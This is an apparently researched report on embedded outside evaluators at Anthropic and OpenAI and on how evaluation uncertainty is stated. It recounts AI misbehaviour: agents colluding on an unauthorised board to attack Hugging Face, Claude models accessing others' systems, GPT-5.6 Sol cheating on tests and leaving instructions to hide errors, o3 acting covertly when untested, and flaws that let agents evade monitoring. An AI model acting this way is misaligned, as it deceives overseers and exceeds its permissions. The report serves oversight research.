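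METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design and smaller decisions. A company can influence a report it has no right to edit, because METR will want its cooperation again. Still, METR reached a conclusion that none of the four companies would have welcomed, and all four participated until the end.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

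After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI why it had happened. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, the researchers initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's report of 26 August 2026 describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident around the same time. The outside reviewers added an independent account of how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

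That conclusion matters for preventing another attack, since locking away the answers wouldn't remove the agents' reason to attack. But three people couldn't read all the records in six days, and they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. In a passage Mother Jones quoted, they acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often left out key details. He also said the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

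The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanation of what the agents were trying to do, which required interpretation. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had itself recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important reviews and have people verify the results. An investigator with more time could check a larger sample by hand, and several companies have since agreed to longer placements of outside evaluators.

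### The incident that Anthropic missed

Anthropic first conducted its own investigation of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR.

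The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models, and no outside team could repeat a search of that size by hand.

As with the question about training pressure in 2025, the prospect of outside scrutiny helped uncover an error before the outsiders had found anything themselves. The fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, also casts doubt on part of an earlier review. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about that model's safety if the public hadn't already been using it for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, so METR's statement about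 public use was still correct. But Anthropic hadn't yet found the incident in its own records, so the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

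## Evaluators working inside the company

For most of METR's reviews, Anthropic decided which documents to send and METR asked questions about them. Embedded evaluators are employed by another organisation but work for a period in the developer's offices and on its systems. They can look for documents that nobody thought to send, and they may notice a problem missing from the developer's written argument.

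Two short exercises in 2026 showed that inside access can reveal faults. In the first, published in March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher carry out a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions.

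OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their labs, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside evaluators to test and seven principles for their work. OpenAI wanted time to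 fix any problems the evaluators found before they published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. But the same fact can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, a new training method might give a company an advantage and also cause its model to hide its reasoning.

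METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during them.

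On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House document that both companies had signed in September but, as thezvi noticed, didn't mention Altman's more demanding pledge. At the end of November, the newest placement, Transluce's, was about to begin.

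### The terms side by side

Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these with press reports and the two developers' announcements. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
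| Length | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — |
| Evaluators on site | Six | Six | — | — |
| Who approves them | — | — | OpenAI, after checks on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | — |
| Systems and models | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training records and models relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one internal-only, with their full reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run |
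| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | — |
| Payment | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
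| Results on internal-only models | METR discussed one in November | Apollo plans to report on internal use | Transluce can't publish them | — |
| Route for disputes | Public objection to redactions | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general procedure |

Accounts of Anthropic's terms differ. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead says that Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can still use information to form its judgement if it is only barred from publishing it.

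Apollo has broad access, but for a narrow subject. Its four claims concern whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and they apply to models and periods agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine the relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing well. These records include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to look for when an unwanted behavior appeared.

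OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce. A log that shows a model deceiving its supervisors will usually also contain something confidential, and if OpenAI withholds the log, Apollo can't easily tell whether it did so to protect the confidential material or to hide the deception.

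Transluce will study OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). It can also try its own tools on the models and request more access as it goes. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers could learn a good deal from the refusals about where OpenAI is least willing to let outsiders look.

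The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on the public models but miss deception in an internal one. The public report could cover only the good result. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority would know about the failure. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had acted on it.

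METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This is the most open-ended of OpenAI's assessments because METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The second will test whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of this second assessment.

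### Goodfire

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software for analysing models' internals to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for this work, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

This could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more directly than an outside report would. But Goodfire is helping to build the models that an evaluator would judge. If it later reported that a training run had gone well, it would partly be assessing its own advice. The blogger thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it doesn't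 change what OpenAI has asked it to do.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. Goodfire said it would have "deep access" to internal models and systems but did not define the phrase.

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's terms at Anthropic belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was its only member in October.

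SecureBio, which had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic can therefore block SecureBio's review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where the company disclosed the gap in its classifier. A right to redact would let Anthropic take the sensible precaution of removing details that a careless reviewer might publish and that could help someone make a weapon, without letting it stop the whole review.

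Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting small lets a company try out an evaluator without risking many secrets. It also gives the evaluator a reason to be tactful, because the company it is criticising decides whether to give it more access and freedom to publish.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and in October was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. It described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage.

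### When an employee tells Apollo something

Employees know things that aren't in the files, and some of the strictest rules in OpenAI's agreements cover the use of what they say. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for leaving its mistakes out of its reports. OpenAI has itself published a comparable case. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

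OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an engineer who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That engineer therefore couldn't raise a problem discreetly without OpenAI knowing about it.

Apollo can't publish the engineer's remark on its own. It can ask OpenAI to attest that the run did reward such omissions and, if OpenAI does so, publish the finding on the company's word. Apollo can also try to prove the point independently by looking up the rewards in the training records, then questioning checkpoints from before and after the run to see whether the model had begun to conceal its mistakes. But it can do this only if the run falls within the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to open.

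If OpenAI declines to attest to something Apollo can't prove, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, it might say that it couldn't rule out a harmful incentive in training. Even a finding that Apollo had proved might be published without its evidence, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential details. Apollo can say how the redaction affects readers' ability to judge the finding.

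Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish a rumour about a company as a finding. A refusal to attest is also ambiguous, since OpenAI would have to refuse if the claim were false. But in that case it could attest to the opposite, so a bare refusal would look somewhat suspicious.

The rule is hardest on the employee. If the list is short, a precise question from Apollo may reveal who talked. The engineer might reasonably decide to say nothing. Apollo would then never learn what to ask, so its report would have no refusal to mention.

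### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a standard for comparison in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter lists five conditions and has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce. They signed in a personal capacity.

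One condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. METR and Transluce come closest because they take no payment for the work. Faculty doesn't meet the condition if Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is significant, which it presumably is. In its announcement, Anthropic also requires independence and rules out evaluators who hold its shares.

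The signatories also want several expert organisations to cover the main risks and to be free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's employees. OpenAI has four assessors, but all are starting with the alignment and safeguards of models during training and internal use. None is working on biological weapons, for example. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of risks, but only METR can investigate in depth.

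On openness, the Forum wants evaluators to be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and to speak to the board without the company filtering what they say. It accepts redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board committee, so OpenAI largely meets the part about the board. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would learn. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even more restrictive. Anthropic's terms for METR, at least as Anthropic announced them, are much closer to this condition.

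Another condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, for unflattering findings. Transluce's published terms contain no such protection. OpenAI can't cut Transluce's pay because Transluce isn't taking its money, but OpenAI could still back out of the larger assessment the two plan to begin in early 2027.

Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. That includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's access at Anthropic roughly meets this standard, apart from any limits on access to model architecture, but none of the OpenAI agreements appears to. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

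The signatories cite the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. By September, METR had used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce had used it for its test of chatbots in mental health crises, and SecureBio had adopted it in its principles. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This should help readers compare its terms with those of other evaluations, but it won't give Transluce any access that OpenAI has refused.

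Steinhardt signed a letter in September asking for employee-level access. In November his organisation, Transluce, accepted a pilot with much less access, which it justifies as a first step. Transluce may be right to accept, since six weeks with unreleased models and internal tests is more than most evaluators get. But if good evaluators accept weak terms, developers have less reason to offer better ones.

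### Does OpenAI give employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an "employee" who can speak only to approved colleagues and has no Slack. Von Arx is concerned because evaluators need to talk to staff to find out what they have overlooked.

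Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the evaluators could investigate and gave each evaluator different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

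Apollo also thinks a fully independent evaluation needs more access than Apollo has. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants all the relevant data, logs and documents, including those a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has studied whether models resist being shut down, gave an example of why this matters. If a model does well on a test of shutdown resistance, outsiders need the training data to tell whether the developer trained it for that test.

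OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learned. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

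The reply about standards is partly right, because no standard binds the whole industry and the Forum itself wants its conditions codified further. But OpenAI had the Forum's letter, AEF-1 and METR's proposal to work from. The critics are mainly holding OpenAI to a promise its chief executive made in September, which the company can keep without an industry standard.

Ahmad has a better argument, because not every claim requires full access to the company to test. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo probably needs reward records and checkpoints more than it needs Slack. But for the claim that no model has attempted subversion inside the company, the best clue might be a message from an engineer puzzled by something strange an agent did, which Apollo couldn't find without access to internal messages.

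OpenAI's terms have also improved. In contract excerpts it published in November 2025, OpenAI treated even the agreement's terms as confidential. Apollo can now publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce has published most of its terms before starting. In the summer, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions, whereas Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affect their conclusions. thezvi welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilots didn't meet Altman's commitment, which seems fair based on the published terms.

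### The limits of METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison. He wrote that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests.

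Krell's company is in the same business as paid security auditors, so he may be inclined to think audits need more people. He still has a point about volume, because six people can read only a tiny sample of Anthropic's records. They can do more if they choose their questions well, as METR did when it asked about training in the 2025 pilot. But if METR doesn't mention some part of Anthropic, that doesn't mean it looked there and found nothing wrong.

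Withholding the model's architecture from METR could also weaken METR's conclusions about hidden reasoning. Anthropic's safety argument has relied partly on the model's limited ability to plan harm without writing the plan down. How much a model can reason without writing depends partly on its architecture. If METR can't see the architecture, it has to infer that ability from the model's behaviour, and a model that hides its abilities could mislead it.

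Anthropic chose METR, just as OpenAI chose its four assessors, and experts told Reuters that this worried them. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence often enough that it doesn't look like a lenient choice. But while a bank regulator can send an examiner whom the bank dislikes, Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access, and the next evaluator would know why. Both companies also rely on METR for some of their most open-ended work, so a danger that METR's methods tend to miss could go unnoticed at both.

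Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of how AI affects Anthropic's research, which raises doubts about how narrow its future redactions will be. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a far broader right than the one Anthropic announced on 15 October. But METR began the eleven-week assessment before that announcement, so earlier terms may have applied.

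METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions about information that Anthropic can't share. This only works for readers who trust the evaluator's judgement.

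### Reports published and reports promised

Evaluators have published several reports based on inside access. METR and Redwood published their account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August and their summary of the tests of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic and its review of the risk report's chapter on automated research. Work on all of these began before Anthropic or OpenAI announced its new agreements, so none is a clear test of the new terms.

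At the end of November 2026, none of the reports planned under OpenAI's new agreements had been published. Apollo had promised one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion, but had not said when its four-month period would start. Transluce's six-week period should end in mid-January 2027 if it starts on time. Transluce also planned to study, in 2027, how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. METR still had to deliver two assessments of OpenAI, and the scope of one had not been agreed. At Anthropic, SecureBio had not finished its review, and METR had promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its coming report.

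## How evaluators state what they do not know

Evaluators can calculate some of the uncertainty in their findings, but they have to describe the rest in words. Suppose Apollo Research reports, after working at OpenAI, that it found no sign of a model trying to subvert its developers. A reader could take that as proof of good behaviour, or suspect that Apollo searched in the wrong places. Readers could judge the finding better if they knew how many records Apollo examined and how likely it was to recognise an attempt.

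### No failures in a thousand tests

If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no failures can calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%.

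For example, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 uses. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905). But if people use the chatbot a million times a day, it gives dangerous advice about 100 times a day. The evaluator can accurately report finding no failures in 1,000 tests, but would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

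When a test finds no failures, a careful report also gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result. For example, it might say "No failures in 1,000 tests, which is compatible with up to three failures per 1,000 uses." At that rate, a million daily uses could still produce 3,000 failures a day. When an evaluator sees a few events instead of none, a confidence interval shows how high the true rate could be, as in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

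The bound assumes that the tests are independent and that the evaluator notices every failure. If an evaluator rewords 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model handles all the versions of a scenario alike, the 1,000 tests provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to 6%. If the scoring program misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Someone trying to make a weapon will search for the rare prompt that works and then use it repeatedly, so the failure rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to how often he will succeed. For claims about safeguards, it's probably more useful to report how many hours skilled attackers spent and what they achieved.

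### The best of many scores

Every test score depends partly on luck, because another set of questions or another run would have given a slightly different result. A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score therefore tends to publish a lucky one. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary according to a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above their true level, and with 27 versions it will be about two.

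In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusted for its opponents' strength. They collected data on two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many variants privately and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

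The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise. Selecting the best score is a problem because, with intervals that wide, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points too high. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

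Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also objected to a simulation that, according to the paper's summary, showed a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. Arena said this figure depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated that a company would gain about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new visitors voted.

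Arena is right about the simulation. The paper gives the gain as 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. These can't both be right, because testing more variants can only increase the expected maximum. Arena is also right that new votes gradually remove the luck from a score, but a company announces its ranking at launch, before most of those votes exist. Arena said it would mark such scores as "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once, so a company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label.

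Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many private variants each company can test at once. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. Still, publishing every score would remove the bias whichever estimate of its size is correct.

Selective reporting can distort safety claims. A company might try ten sets of safety questions and report only the one its model did best on. A careful report states how many tests its authors ran, including those they left out of the summary.

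### Whether the test measures what it claims to

More votes don't help if voters reward the wrong thing, such as a confident tone. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A margin of error doesn't account for it, because an evaluator can measure the wrong property precisely.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The team, led from the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keyword searches, a language model and finally human readers to narrow these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Then 29 experts examined how each paper defined what it measured, chose its questions and scored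 the answers.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions used in alignment tests, such as those of "harmlessness", were often contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% might rank one model above another without showing that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

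These percentages also depend on judgement. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first (a score of 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Other reviewers could arrive at different figures, though probably not different enough to make statistical testing look common.

Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. One measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias measure companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model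 had mainly improved at reasoning.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. As Desai and colleagues point out, two tests may define a concept differently and both measure it well. A company that claims its model is "less biased" because of one score should therefore say which kind of bias it means.

Sometimes a benchmark's answers are wrong. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI, contains mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 found what looked like fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version on 12 June, after people had checked the findings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

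Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the FrontierMath problems. Epoch found the errors more than a year after developers began advertising their models' scores. Scores rose for every model in the new version, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore better evidence of how models ranked than of how much any model could do.

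An error in the answer key usually marks a correct answer as a mistake, so the model appears less able than it is. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this could lead a company to conclude that its model was below the danger threshold.

Benchmarks other than FrontierMath also contain errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 (34%) of 200 randomly sampled tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. BIRD's team had changed only 21 of those 68 tasks in a November 2025 update. Other evaluators can easily follow Epoch's example in handling errors. Epoch announced the problem before it had finished the corrections, published the number of changes, and kept the old version available for comparison.

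### Poor results and good behaviour

Even a valid test with correct answers can underestimate a model if the evaluator gives it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computing time. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. When OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, Epoch's test gave it 11% on FrontierMath, someone involved in that test wrote in a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI had reported 32%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing time or tested it on a different set of problems, but said that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

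Either figure could be an honest measurement, but an evaluator who had only the 11% might have concluded that the model couldn't do most of what OpenAI said it could. A careful evaluator therefore describes the tools and the budget, and reports how much the score rose with more computing time. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

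A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo and OpenAI found that o3's rate of covert actions nearly doubled when they removed its reasoning about being tested.

Evaluation awareness can also make the calculated upper bound on rare failures too low. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. If it behaves well in all of these too, the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 3%, ten times the bound the evaluator would calculate from all 1,000. In practice nobody knows how many tests a model has recognised, since it may not say so in its output, so the true bound is uncertain too.

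Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic and by reporting how often a model mentioned being tested. If the developer allows it, they can also compare the model's behaviour with and without thoughts of being tested. None of this fully solves the problem, so it is safer for a report to say "the model behaved well in our tests" than "the model is well behaved".

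### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which nearly all these difficulties appeared. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take for each software task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds the task length at which the chance falls to 50%.

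Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and METR (2026) published the result of each choice:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
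|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A model that cheats couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cheating is unrelated to whether the model could do the task |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — | Getting round the test is as good as doing the task |

None of these assumptions is very plausible. Counting cheating as failure may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

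The intervals show only part of the uncertainty. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate ends at 40 hours, well below the estimate METR got by discarding the same attempts. A confidence interval covers chance variation under one method, but not the possibility that the method is wrong. METR showed this uncertainty about method by publishing all three estimates, and said it considered none of them robust.

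METR also had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had increased its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range it could test. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could give a fairly narrow range of 75 to 350 minutes, which it stated before the point estimate of 162 minutes.

The 270-hour result for Sol counts cheating as success, and METR attached a warning to it. The figure describes how long a task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running, a distinction that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) makes explicitly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, but a headline such as "OpenAI's new model does seven weeks of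 work on its own" would leave out the warning and confuse task length with running time.

The opposite headline, "OpenAI's new model no better than Claude Opus 4.6", would be just as misleading. It would rest on the 11.3-hour figure, which is about level with the older Anthropic model's. Several outlets avoided both mistakes by putting the cheating or the scoring rules in the headline. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* calls Sol's cheating rate the highest ever recorded among publicly tested models, whereas METR had compared only models it had run with one particular piece of software. METR also warned that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

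METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR told readers that it was relying on this evidence, which is weaker than a good measurement would have been.

METR also found the misbehaviour reassuring in one way. OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing things, so METR thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to hide it. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves few test results that could show whether a model had improved or had only become better at hiding. METR says outsiders would need deep access to the company's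 internal systems to tell the difference.

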